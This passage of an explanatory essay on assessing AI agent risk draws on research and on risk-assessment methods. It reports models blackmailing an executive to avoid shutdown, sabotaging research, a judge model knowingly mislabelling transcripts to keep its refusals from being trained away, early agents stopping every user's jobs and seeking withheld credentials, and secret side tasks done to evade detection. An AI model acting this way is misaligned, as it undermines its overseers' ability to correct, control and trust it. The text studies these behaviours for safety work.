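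Even with these limits, METR's method suits the problem better than a test of a single model at release. METR assessed each company's agents together with the monitoring around them. It could not have learned from the model alone whether anyone would notice a rogue deployment. METR also plans to repeat the assessment.

### The October review

METR returned to Anthropic in October to review the August report. Jurkovic and colleagues attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

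METR describes its review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during the publication process.

If limited capabilities are the main protection, the developer needs to know when those limits disappear. That was already becoming difficult in August. Axios reports that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements. A model could therefore become much more capable of harm without a corresponding rise in its test scores.

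### What a list of pathways can miss

Anthropic's low rating also depends on its pathways covering the important dangers. Mowshowitz disagrees that they do, and thinks many of them require almost cartoonish villainy. Mowshowitz's counterexample is the series of OpenAI failures that led up to a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The hack itself could count as intentional harm, but there was also incidental damage to OpenAI's training pipeline, and therefore to safety research. That damage didn't require a model that wanted to corrupt research.

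Anthropic's definitions are broader than the names of the pathways suggest. In April the company counted any added risk from a misaligned action, even if the risk was only a side effect. For example, the threat model covers an agent that skips a permission check to finish a job sooner and unintentionally damages a training dataset.

In April, Anthropic justified its list of pathways by calling them "sufficiently representative of the risks we intend this report to cover", and one of its main claims in August was that its threat modelling was sufficient. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic mostly supports that claim by taking the clearest or strongest form of a type of harm, explaining why current models are unlikely to cause it, and inferring that the whole type is unlikely.

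That inference works when the weaker forms of a harm need the same abilities as the strongest one. For example, a model that can't hide a small unauthorised operation probably can't hide a large one. It works less well for incidental harm, because an agent that damages a dataset by accident doesn't need to hide anything.

Mowshowitz also compares the list to a test whose questions the student has already seen. Anthropic wrote down eight dangers and then explained how it had dealt with each. Its success with those eight would be better evidence of how its safeguards would handle unexpected dangers if it had built them without those eight in mind. Outsiders could help provide that evidence by drawing up a new list of dangers and checking how well the existing safeguards handle it.

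Anthropic could reply that it doesn't have to foresee every danger if it can notice harm and respond in time. Mowshowitz doubts this too, because the company found the break-ins from its hacking tests only after events at OpenAI prompted a retrospective search. The reply is more convincing when the harm is easy to notice. People notice when their computing jobs are deleted because they want them back, but a flaw that a weak safety test failed to find can easily go unnoticed.

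The first pathway on Anthropic's list covers poor work on safety tests if the model is sandbagging, or deliberately holding back, but not if it makes honest mistakes because it is worse at writing the tests than its developers think. The tests miss the new model's flaw in both cases, so a developer should check the quality of its models' safety work even when it has no reason to suspect their motives.

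## Why behaviour and access are not independent

The calculations so far have mostly held a model's incident rate fixed while changing its position, but in practice each affects the other. Giving a model tools, teammates or different instructions can change how often it misbehaves, and its incidents may cluster on the tasks where they do the most harm. Operators also tend to give a well-behaved model more access, so a lower incident rate can lead to a riskier position.

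### The same model in different settings

Suppose two hospitals use the same model to answer doctors' questions about drug interactions. The first hospital's software passes each question to the model and shows the doctor the first reply. The second hospital's software requires the model to collect the patient's history, current medications and allergies before it recommends anything. When a doctor asks whether two drugs are safe together, the first system answers the question as written, while the second replies by requesting a list of what else the patient is taking.

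Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, use a similar example to argue that an assessor can't predict how either system will behave by testing the model alone. They write behaviour as a function of three things:

*B = f(M, S, C)*

*M* is the model itself. *S* is the scaffolding, meaning the instructions, memory, tools and interface that developers put around the model. *C* is the context, which includes the users, the tasks and how people oversee the work. The two hospitals have the same *M* but a different *S*.

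Vishwarupe and colleagues also tested three models in four scaffolds, producing 180 transcripts. Coders scored each transcript from 0 to 2 for how well the model helped the user check its answer. A scaffold that called for this help raised Claude Opus 4.7's average score from 0.42 to the maximum of 2. The same scaffold had no measurable effect on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which averaged 0.33 throughout. An operator that switches models therefore can't assume that its old safeguards will still work. The experiment was small, with about 15 transcripts per combination, and it measured a useful behaviour rather than a harmful one.

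A much larger experiment found that scaffolding usually matters less. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. Each model answered questions directly and inside three scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored answers. Two of the scaffolds lowered the average safety score by less than one percentage point. The third, map-reduce, which splits a question into parts for separate copies of the model to answer, lowered it by 7.3 points. The type of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in results, compared with 15.1% for the choice of test.

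Those averages hide large changes in opposite directions. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered the safety score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8 points. Some of this may be due to the test format, because splitting the questions often removed the multiple-choice options, and Gringras found that switching between multiple-choice and open-ended questions could change scores by about 5 to 20 points. An operator can reasonably expect most scaffolds to have a small effect on tests like these, but can't tell from the average whether its own model will be an exception. The tests also involved answering questions, so they provide little evidence about what happens when a model gains access to real systems.

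### From chat to tools

The best-known evidence on this comes from experiments that Anthropic published in 2025 on what it called *agentic misalignment*. Researchers had models from several companies act as agents in fictional workplaces. In one scenario, the model had access to company email and learned that it faced a shutdown and that an executive was having an affair. Some models blackmailed him to avoid being shut down. Other scenarios gave models an opportunity to commit corporate espionage or murder.

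In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues attribute this behaviour in Claude 4, which Anthropic was selling at the time, largely to a gap in its safety training. Nearly all of that training used conversations in which the model had no tools. This had worked well enough for models that people mainly chatted with, but it did not prepare Claude 4 to act as an agent in an ethical dilemma. Kutasov and colleagues think the model then fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, which included science fiction about badly behaved AI.

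Two of their findings support this explanation. Adding descriptions of tools to the safety training substantially reduced misalignment in the scenarios, even though the training tasks didn't require any tools. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 also sabotaged cancer research significantly more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, perhaps because the safety training had shaped how "Claude" behaves. A company that gives its assistant a custom name might therefore change the incident rate without changing any tool or permission.

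Chat training can carry over to agents if it teaches the right things. Kutasov and colleagues trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of a model resisting temptations much like those in the tests, which cut the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the model also explained its ethical reasons cut it to about 3%. Conversations in which the model gave careful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma worked as well as the largest set of test-like examples, with about 1/28 of the data.

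Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the agentic misalignment test, according to The Next Web (2026). That is an improvement, but a score of zero on a familiar test doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after Anthropic trained it on similar scenarios. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

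Outside researchers have also rerun the blackmail and espionage scenarios. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports 48 runs across several models, and the models never took the harmful action. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be as high as 6%. The paper calls for harder and less public scenarios, since a model may have learned about the published ones.

### Whether the model thinks it is a test

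A model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested will have a higher incident rate in deployment than in testing. The evidence for this effect is mixed. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that suppressing Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in a test raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%. The model's apparent reform therefore depended partly on recognising the test.

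Telling a model that the situation is real may not have the same effect. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reran the blackmail scenario on a specially trained version of Qwen, a Chinese model. Without any such statement, the model blackmailed Kyle in 13 of 120 runs. With a statement that this was a real deployment, it did so in 8, 13 or 20 of 120 runs, depending on where the statement appeared in the prompt. But the model mentioned that it might be in a test in only five of the 120 runs without the statement, so there may have been little suspicion to remove.

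Models that suspect they are being tested don't always behave well, either. In another simulation, Lynch and colleagues assigned Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to an AI safety project that included an experiment it objected to. Gemini secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of the 12 runs in which it said the scenario might be a test, and in four of the eight in which it didn't say so. These samples are too small to rule out a difference in either direction.

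### Teams that check less

The other agents a model works with are part of its setting too, even when they are copies of the same model. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. The single agent and the team each had to build a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

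No program could meet both goals in the instructions, which were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis. Catching 27 of them would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, so the agents had to decide how many missed cases to accept in order to save money.

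With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program missed about 17 more of the 28 sepsis cases than the single agent's program did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only about 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1.

The main reason seems to be that no one in the team took responsibility for the whole program. Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, whether any noticed harm to patients, and whether any tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often than agents working alone. Across all five models, working alone raised the safety score by an average of 24 points. After the researchers accounted for the three behaviours, the difference shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

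The agents in the team were often following their instructions. Each programmer had one part to build, and many stayed within that part even when they saw a problem elsewhere. An operator wants a lone agent with access to a production database to stay within its assigned task. In the team, the same behaviour allowed a dangerous program to pass through nine agents. So a disposition that usually prevents harm can contribute to it when the agent's position changes.

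Neither having the agents review one another's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole system and authorised to change any part of it. On the sepsis task, this raised the safety score by 32 points over the ordinary team. The remedy gives one agent more access, which is another reason not to assume that the narrowest permissions always produce the least harm.

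The results don't support adding a general penalty for teams to any model's incident rate. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points compared with 12 to 17 for the others. The reduced checking also explained the gap less well on that task. All the models came from Anthropic, and both tasks forced a choice between safety and a business goal, which many real jobs don't require.

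### When incidents cluster on costly tasks

Even within one position, the incident rate can vary from task to task. The formula for expected harm multiplies an average rate by an average loss, which gives the right answer only if the two are unrelated. The general version has an extra term:

*E[pL] = E[p] × E[L] + Cov(p, L)*

Here *p* is the probability of an incident on a particular task, and *L* is the loss an incident would cause on that task after any mitigation. *E* is the average over all tasks. *Cov* is the covariance, which is positive if incidents are more likely on tasks where *L* is large, negative if they are more likely on tasks where *L* is small, and zero if neither is true.

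Suppose an agent does a million tasks a year. On 999,000 of them an incident would cost $1, and on the other 1,000 it would cost $10,000. The average incident rate is 0.1%, so the operator expects 1,000 incidents. The expected loss depends on where they fall:

| Where incidents fall | On ordinary tasks | On high-stakes tasks | Expected loss | Part due to covariance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
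| Only on ordinary tasks | 1,000 | 0 | $1,000 | −$9,999 |
| No relation to stakes | 999 | 1 | $10,999 | $0 |
| One in 100 on high-stakes tasks | 990 | 10 | $100,990 | $89,991 |
| Only on high-stakes tasks | 0 | 1,000 | $10,000,000 | $9,989,001 |

An operator that knew only the average rate and the average loss, about $11, would estimate $10,999 in every case. The true figure could be 11 times lower or 900 times higher. Those extremes are unlikely, but in the third row, moving only nine of the 1,000 incidents from ordinary tasks to high-stakes ones raises the expected loss ninefold, an increase the operator could not detect from its total number of incidents.

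A model's tendency to work around restrictions could show up mostly in high-stakes tasks even if the model isn't targeting them. People put most of their restrictions around things they value. A company is more likely to require approval for a bank transfer than for an edit to a help page, so an agent has more opportunities to work around a restriction when it handles transfers. High-stakes tasks may also be harder or more urgent, which makes shortcuts more tempting.

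Misbehaviour may also become less likely as the stakes rise. A model may take more care when the stakes are obvious, and people may give it clearer warnings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that the final version still took reckless shortcuts in many lower-stakes settings, but that the company had not seen it repeat the severe misbehaviour of earlier versions. This is weak evidence of a negative covariance, because the model also had fewer chances to misbehave in high-stakes settings than in everyday ones.

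Lynch and colleagues' work on AI judges provides the clearest experimental evidence that consequences can affect the incident rate. They showed a judge model transcripts in which another model refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, such as an instruction to help maintain a system for monitoring citizens. The judge had to label whether the other model had complied, and the correct answer was always that it had not.

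When the prompt didn't mention how the label would be used, Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 27.8% of the time. When the prompt said that developers would use "non-compliant" transcripts to train such refusals out of future models, the error rate rose to 85.6%. In some of its written reasoning, the model admitted that the honest label was "non-compliant" and then gave the other label to protect the refusal.

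High stakes alone did not cause these errors. In a third version of the prompt, developers would use transcripts labelled "compliant" as the bad examples. The label still affected future models, but Mythos Preview's error rate was only 16.7%, probably because labelling honestly now protected the behaviour the model favoured. The relevant covariance is therefore between the incident rate and consequences that conflict with the model's preferences. A developer could find such conflicts more easily than it could check every high-stakes task.

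The effect also depended on the prompt's wording. A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's error rate from 85.6% to 6.7%, mostly because the model then declined to give a label. Lynch and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that Claude models tend to care about, and models from other companies made far fewer errors. GPT-5.5 was wrong 11.1% of the time on the prompt where Mythos Preview was wrong 85.6% of the time.

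### Coincidence or trigger

In its April risk assessment, Anthropic argues that narrow misalignment will rarely coincide with a good opportunity for harm. If a flaw appears only in a few unusual contexts, those contexts probably won't include the model's best opportunities to do damage. Anthropic also saw no reason to expect such flaws to be strategic. This view is close to the second row of the table, where incidents have no relation to stakes.

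The same assessment concedes, though, that a model's propensity to do something harmful may be correlated with how good the opportunity looks. It adds that most of the harm from undermining important research may come from rare opportunities with unusually large effects. If so, even a weak correlation could matter more than the average incident rate.

Mowshowitz, responding to the August version of Anthropic's argument, thinks the opportunity itself may trigger misalignment, or the model's confidence that it isn't in training or a test may do so. He suspects that context-dependent misalignment could be even more dangerous than misalignment that appears everywhere. A model that misbehaved only under such a trigger would look almost perfect in ordinary use, because nearly all of its incidents would fall in the bottom row of the table.

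To do this deliberately, a model has to recognise good opportunities, and Anthropic has some evidence that Mythos Preview wasn't reliable at that. The company asked the model to complete secret side tasks only when it was confident it could avoid detection. In one set of tests, the best version of these instructions led it to attempt a single task, and it succeeded undetected about 35% of the time. In another set, the same instructions made it attempt fewer tasks and succeed less often on those it tried. Anthropic admits that these tests don't match the opportunities a model would have to judge in real life.

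Mythos Preview was better at suspecting that it was being tested. Anthropic's analysis suggests that it privately considered this possibility in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026, *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*). When Anthropic suppressed the relevant internal representations, the model became modestly more willing to go along with harmful instructions and misuse, but its deception and power-seeking changed little.

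This evidence makes the deliberate version of Mowshowitz's trigger less likely for Mythos Preview. It is less reassuring about later models, which may judge opportunities better. It also does not rule out the simpler kind of clustering, in which an agent meets more restrictions on high-stakes tasks and works around some of them.

### How good behaviour earns access

Anthropic's system card uses the analogy of a mountaineering guide to explain how Mythos Preview could be better aligned than earlier models and still pose more risk. An experienced guide may be more careful than a novice and still put clients in more danger, because clients hire experienced guides for harder climbs and can follow them to more remote places. The added danger of these climbs can outweigh the guide's extra care.

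Anthropic's use of Mythos Preview followed this pattern. As the model proved reliable, staff used it more widely, often allowing it to do more with less frequent human involvement. The company then saw more incidents than with earlier models, even though Mythos Preview had a lower rate of reckless tool use in tests. Anthropic attributes the increase mainly to wider use, and to a lesser extent to slightly worse behaviour in early versions.

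When a researcher asked one of those early versions to stop a single evaluation job, it stopped all similar jobs for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. Others searched for login credentials and reached resources that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. The company had not realised how risky these versions were when it first gave them to staff, partly because its automated tests did not closely imitate long sessions on networked computers. It learned about some of the behaviour only after widening access.

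A test of destructive actions shows that a small increase in access can cancel an improvement in behaviour. Anthropic gave models difficult tasks in a simulated production system, with time pressure and no human to consult. The final Mythos Preview took destructive actions in 0.3% of cases and was ineffective in another 0.5%, for example because it gave up without looking for a safe solution. The combined failure rate of 0.8% was a significant improvement on all of Anthropic's previous models, but only the 0.3% is relevant when calculating the damage from destructive actions.

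Suppose an older model took destructive actions on 3% of such tasks, ten times the new model's rate. It would cause 30 incidents in 1,000 tasks. The new model would also cause 30 if the operator trusted it with 10,000 tasks. The gain would also disappear if the number of tasks stayed the same but each incident did ten times as much damage.

Giving the safer model the riskier job still makes sense when the jobs already exist. Suppose a company has two jobs of 1,000 tasks a year each, and an incident costs $100 in one and $10,000 in the other. It has two models, one with an incident rate of 0.1% and the other with a rate of 1%. Expected harm is $11,000 a year if the safer model does the job with the $10,000 incidents, and $100,100 if the models are swapped.

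In the guide comparison, the danger comes from climbs that nobody would have attempted with a novice. Suppose the company is so pleased with the careful model that it creates a third job, with another 1,000 tasks and a loss of $1 million per incident. That job alone adds $1 million a year in expected harm. The job may still be worth creating, but the company should compare the value of the work with the new risk. The model's improvement over its predecessor is not enough to justify the job.

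Verma and Tkeshelashvili, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, think a mountain guide is the wrong comparison. Climbers choose their guide and can decide not to climb. People who rely on AI are more like passengers on a commercial flight, where the AI is the engine and to some extent the plane. The objection doesn't change Anthropic's arithmetic, but it adds two problems. The people who widen a model's access are often not the ones who would be harmed, and once an organisation depends on the model, it can't easily take the access away.

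### Clean records and commercial pressure

Operators often decide how much to trust an agent from its record, but an agent that works around restrictions on one task in 1,000 has a 67% chance of completing 400 trial tasks without an incident. If the operator then gives it access to a more valuable system, it still has the same disposition. The record is even less informative if the trial tasks were all low-stakes and incidents happen mostly on high-stakes ones.

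Success also creates pressure to remove checks. If an agent has gone months without a visible problem, the time people spend approving its work starts to look wasted, and a competitor that has dropped the approvals can work faster. Stix and colleagues expect this kind of economic pressure to widen AI systems' access. Stein found that a growing share of agent tools can change things, which is consistent with this but doesn't show what caused the growth.

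Stix and colleagues think society will probably enter what they call a *state of vulnerability* unless it manages these pressures strategically. In that state, advanced AI systems would already have enough resources, access and capability to cause a loss of control, or could get them without help. Solving alignment would not make this state safe, because an ordinary malfunction could still cause a loss of control. The argument is theoretical, and they don't estimate how likely any particular scenario is.

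Companies can resist the pressure to expand access. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to a limited group of partners after a large jump in the model's hacking ability, and urged them not to use it where reckless actions could cause harm that is hard to reverse. In the autumn, after a series of incidents, it removed web access from its internal tests. But a company whose agent has caused no visible trouble gets no such warning, so it needs to decide in advance what evidence would justify the next increase in access.

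## How to assess a disposition in a given position

An operator that wants to decide in advance what evidence would justify more access can assess the disposition and the position together, in six steps:

1. Describe the position.
2. List what the disposition would do there.
3. Test the whole system as people will use it.
4. Estimate the incident rate, the loss per incident and the unmitigated share, each as a range.
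5. Decide how much access to grant.
6. Reassess when the tools, the permissions or the model change.

Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to pay its suppliers. When an invoice doesn't match the purchase order, the agent has to hold it until a clerk approves it. The hospital wants to know how much harm the agent could do in this job if it tends to work around restrictions.

### Describing the position

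The description should cover the agent's access and also what happens to its output:

| What to record | The invoice agent |
| --- | --- |
| Use | Match 100,000 invoices a year to purchase orders and pay them |
| Tools | Email, the order database, the payment system |
| Permissions | Pay matching invoices up to $50,000; hold all others for a clerk |
| Who acts on the output | The bank, the same day; managers who plan budgets from the agent's monthly summary |
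| What can be undone | Any payment until the bank sends it at 5 p.m.; after that, only if the recipient returns the money |

Somebody should check the table by logging in with the agent's credential and trying different actions. The hospital might discover that the credential also allows changes to purchase orders, which nobody intended.

The assessor then lists the ways the agent could get around the restriction. The agent could edit the purchase order until it matches the invoice, split one large invoice into two small ones, or record the clerk's approval itself. For each route, the assessor writes down who would notice, how soon, and how much money would be gone by then. Some routes need no further study because the hospital can close them. For example, the agent can do its job without editing purchase orders, so the hospital can remove that permission.

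The list will miss some routes, so the tests should be able to reveal others. For this reason, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, commits AI developers that sign it to open-ended testing of their most advanced models.

### Testing the whole system

The hospital should test the agent with the same model version, instructions, memory, tools and approval steps that it will have at work, because changing any of these can change its behaviour. It can connect the agent to a copy of the payment system that moves no real money. The Code similarly requires developers' tests to at least match the model's expected use, for example with "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access".

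The tests also need situations that tempt the agent. An invoice that matches its order gives the agent nothing to work around, so the hospital should include many that don't match. In some of these cases, an angry supplier should threaten to stop delivering drugs.

People and monitors are part of the system too. The hospital could mix 50 forged approvals into the clerks' normal work and count how many they catch. If they catch 45, the unmitigated share is about 10%, with a plausible range of 4% to 20%. The clerks shouldn't know which week the test is happening, or they will be unusually careful.

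### What clean tests can show

Suppose the agent processes 3,000 test invoices without a single workaround. If its true incident rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of *n* clean tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving for *p* gives a simple rule:

*Upper bound ≈ 3 / n*

For 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.1%, or 100 incidents in 100,000 invoices. The true rate may be far lower. The bound means only that an agent with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. If the agent had failed one test, the bound would be about 4.7/*n*, or 0.16%.

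Demonstrating a very low rate therefore takes many tests. In the earlier database example, the developer had to cut the incident rate to one in 500,000 to bring expected harm back to $1,000 a year. Showing that by testing alone would take 1.5 million tests without an incident, so narrowing the agent's credential would probably be easier.

The bound also depends on which invoices count as tests. If only 300 of the 3,000 invoices were mismatched, the agent had only 300 opportunities to work around the hold, and the bound is 1% of mismatched invoices. That still allows 100 incidents a year if one in ten real invoices is mismatched, and 300 if three in ten are.

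Repeating the same tests adds less evidence than it seems to. Suppose the hospital writes 30 scenarios and runs each one 100 times. If the agent's behaviour depends mostly on the scenario, these runs are closer to 30 independent tests than to 3,000. Even if the agent passes every run, it could still misbehave in up to about 10% of scenarios. A random sample can also include too few high-value tasks. If one invoice in 100 is for more than $25,000, 3,000 randomly chosen invoices include only about 30 that large, so the hospital should test large invoices separately.

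This bound can be wrong if the tests differ from real use. Suppose 1% of real invoices come with a threat to stop deliveries, but none of the test invoices do. An agent that worked around the hold whenever a supplier made such a threat would pass all 3,000 tests and then cause 1,000 incidents a year, ten times the bound. More tests of the same kind would lower the bound without making it more accurate. The same error can occur if a model recognises tests and behaves better in them.

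The Code calls the missing quality *external validity*, which means that test results can be used to predict behaviour outside the test. It suggests that developers document how the test environment differs from the real one. For the hospital, a better check would be to let the agent process real invoices for a few months while a clerk makes the payments. The agent would deal with real suppliers and deadlines, but it might still behave differently once it controlled the money.

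### Estimating with ranges

The hospital now has some evidence for each factor. The test results are consistent with up to 100 incidents a year, and the assessor guesses that the true number is at least one. Past payment errors suggest an average loss of $1,000 to $20,000 per incident. Based on the forged approvals, the unmitigated share is between 4% and 20%.

Multiplying all the low ends gives an expected harm of $40 a year, and multiplying all the high ends gives $400,000. Both are unlikely, because every factor would have to be at its extreme at once. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) recommends a *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each factor from its range and combines them. If the three factors are independent, each follows a bell-shaped distribution on a logarithmic scale, and each range has a 90% chance of containing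 the true value, then 90% of results fall between about $230 and $70,000. The middle result is $4,000, but the average is about $18,000 because the high results are so far above the middle. The hospital should use the average when it compares expected harm with the cost of a safeguard.

The incident rate is the largest source of uncertainty in this wide range. It is uncertain by a factor of 100, compared with 20 for the loss and five for the unmitigated share. More varied tests of the agent would therefore help more than another round of tests with forged approvals.

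### Why multiplying ranks can mislead

Many organisations avoid these estimates by using a *risk matrix*, a table that combines a rank for likelihood with a rank for severity. An assessor might give a risk 3 for likelihood and 4 for severity, then multiply them to get 12. However, ranks only show order, so a severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2 but not necessarily twice as bad.

In the following example, likelihood 1 means one incident a year and severity 1 means a loss of $100. Each step up either scale is a tenfold increase.

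| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Ranks multiplied | Expected loss a year | Ranks added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 (100 incidents) | 4 ($100,000) | 12 | $10 million | 7 |
| B | 2 (10 incidents) | 3 ($10,000) | 6 | $100,000 | 5 |
| C | 1 (1 incident) | 5 ($1 million) | 5 | $1 million | 6 |

Risk A scores twice as high as B, but its expected loss is 100 times larger. The score also puts B ahead of C, even though C's expected loss is ten times B's. Adding the ranks gives the right order here because each step on both scales is a tenfold increase. Adding them would be unreliable if one scale rose tenfold at each step and the other only doubled.

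*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that such errors are a general problem. Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases less than 10%. Krisper retells one of Cox's examples, in which one machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, the second leak would arguably get the higher rating, even though the first machine loses 52.5 pounds a week.

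Cox also found that risk matrices can be "worse than useless" when frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe, because they can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. AI positions may well follow this pattern, since a chatbot causes many minor incidents, while a laboratory agent might cause a single severe one.

Cox advised using risk matrices with caution and explaining the judgements behind them, while Krisper would abandon them. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) bases the matrix on probabilistic forecasts to make weather warnings coherent. The Code lets developers choose whether to express a risk as a word such as "moderate", a matrix of words, or a matrix with percentages and amounts in euros.

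People often lack good numbers for AI, which is the usual defence of ranks, but a range can express the same uncertainty. "Between $1,000 and $20,000" is as easy to guess as "moderate", and the hospital can check it against the next ten incidents. A matrix still seems reasonable for a first sort, such as choosing which five of a company's 50 agents to assess properly.

### Deciding on access

The hospital could also approve the agent with added safeguards. A rule that stops the agent from recording approvals might cost $2,000 to set up, much less than the expected harm of $18,000 a year. An extra clerk at $60,000 a year would cost more than the harm the clerk could prevent. The hospital also needs protection against a rare disaster. Its $50,000 limit applies to each invoice, so an agent that paid 1,000 bad invoices in a day could lose $50 million. A daily limit on total payments would cap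 that loss at little cost.

Someone then has to decide whether the *residual risk*, the risk that remains after all the safeguards are in place, is acceptable. *Acceptable Misalignment* (Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) argues that no method can align an autonomous system completely, partly because people disagree about values and their values change over time. The paper is about robots that keep learning after deployment, but much of its argument also applies to software agents. It argues that developers should stop treating maximum alignment as the goal and ask under what conditions the remaining incidents would be acceptable. It sets three conditions for the residual risk.

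First, the risk must be limited. Van Lier and colleagues consider the likelihood and severity of harm, how many people the system could harm, how vulnerable those people are, whether the harm is reversible and whether small harms could add up. Even a frequent failure may be tolerable if its effects are easy to contain and repair.

Second, people must be able to justify the risk publicly. Whether they can depends on who bears the risk, who has the power to accept it and who can get protection or compensation. The hospital would lose most of the money from a bad payment, so its finance director is a reasonable person to accept that risk. In the biology laboratory, the director gains from faster experiments but a technician could get infected, so the director's approval isn't enough to justify the risk, even if the expected harm is small. At a minimum, technicians should know about the risk,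 have a say in the decision and be able to stop a run.

Third, people must be able to change the judgement later, when new risks appear.

Van Lier and colleagues would give the decision to a group that understands the setting, including practitioners, regulators, ethicists and other people with a stake in it. The group lists the ways the system could fail in its intended role, then reaches one of three verdicts:

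- The risk is acceptable.
- The risk is unacceptable, and nobody should use the system in that role.
- The risk could become acceptable if somebody reduces it first.

The third verdict would suit the invoice agent until the hospital has removed its permission to edit orders and set a daily limit.

A group like this would be too slow and expensive to convene for every chatbot, so it makes most sense for positions where the harm could be severe or fall on people who don't benefit. Van Lier and colleagues don't say who would make sure developers follow the process, how it would work for systems based on language models, or what should happen if the group's members disagree.

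Even without a group, an operator can keep the decision away from the people who most want the agent. A manager who has promised savings from automation, for example, has a reason to choose optimistic ranges. Under the Code, one way for a large AI developer to meet its commitments is a similar separation, in which the senior executive responsible for supporting and monitoring risk management doesn't also run research or product development. The Code also generally requires outside evaluators, with exceptions such as models that are similar to ones already judged safe.

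### When to reassess

An assessment applies only to the system the assessor tested. The hospital should repeat the relevant steps if it raises the payment limit, adds a tool, switches models or starts using the monthly summary for a different purpose. Near misses, such as a bad payment that a clerk happens to catch, are also evidence about the incident rate.

Under the Code, developers must update their report on a model when they have reason to think their case for accepting its risks no longer holds. The Code's examples include access to additional tools, a material change in how people use the model, and serious incidents or near misses. A developer that deliberately changes a model must finish the new assessment before putting the changed model on the market. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

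The hospital doesn't have to repeat the whole assessment after every change. A higher payment limit changes the possible loss, but the clerks' record of catching forgeries still mostly applies if they see the larger invoices too. A new model is a bigger change, because 3,000 clean tests of the old model are weak evidence about the new one.

### Vetting people for government jobs

The US government already rates positions before deciding how closely to examine the people in them. According to *Position Designation Automated Tool (PDT)*, a page from OPM, the government's personnel office, officials use a job's duties to judge how much damage misconduct in it could do. Federal rules require agencies to rate each covered job as high, moderate or low risk. OPM says officials also consider the job's effect on national security, and the final rating determines what kind of background investigation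 the person needs.

An AI operator could follow the same order and rate the position before assessing the model. It might require 300 tests without a failure for a low-risk position and 30,000 for a high-risk one, which would put upper bounds of 1% and 0.01% on the failure rate. Setting the requirement first would also make it harder to stop testing as soon as the results look good.

The comparison with a person fails in one important way, because a person usually holds one job while a model can hold thousands at once. If 400 hospitals use the same invoice agent, each might rate the position as moderate risk, even though one faulty update could affect them all. No single hospital can see the combined risk, so the developer or a regulator has to assess it.

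A background investigation also relies on the person staying more or less the same. A developer can replace a model overnight and keep the old name, which is more like hiring somebody new.

Timing is another difference. Under an old Department of the Interior manual, an employee whose job moved to a higher risk level could stay in the job as long as the new investigation started within 14 working days. The invoice agent would pay about 5,600 invoices in that time, so it makes more sense to finish assessing an AI agent before widening its access.

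### Rating hazards in cars

Car makers use a scheme closer to the expected-harm formula. Under the international standard ISO 26262, engineers rank each hazardous situation on three scales. *Severity* is how badly people could be hurt. *Exposure* is how often or for how long the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. *Controllability* is whether the driver or others could avoid the harm, with a higher rank if they probably couldn't.

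The engineers then add the ranks. Krisper explains that a total of up to 6 requires only ordinary quality management, while totals of 7, 8, 9 and 10 correspond to safety levels A to D, each with much stricter requirements than the one before. Dropping from D to C can halve the development effort, so a lot of money may depend on one borderline rank. The boundaries between ranks are also vague. One exposure rank covers situations that happen a few times a year and the next covers those that happen once a month or more, so it is unclear where a situation that happens eight times a year belongs.

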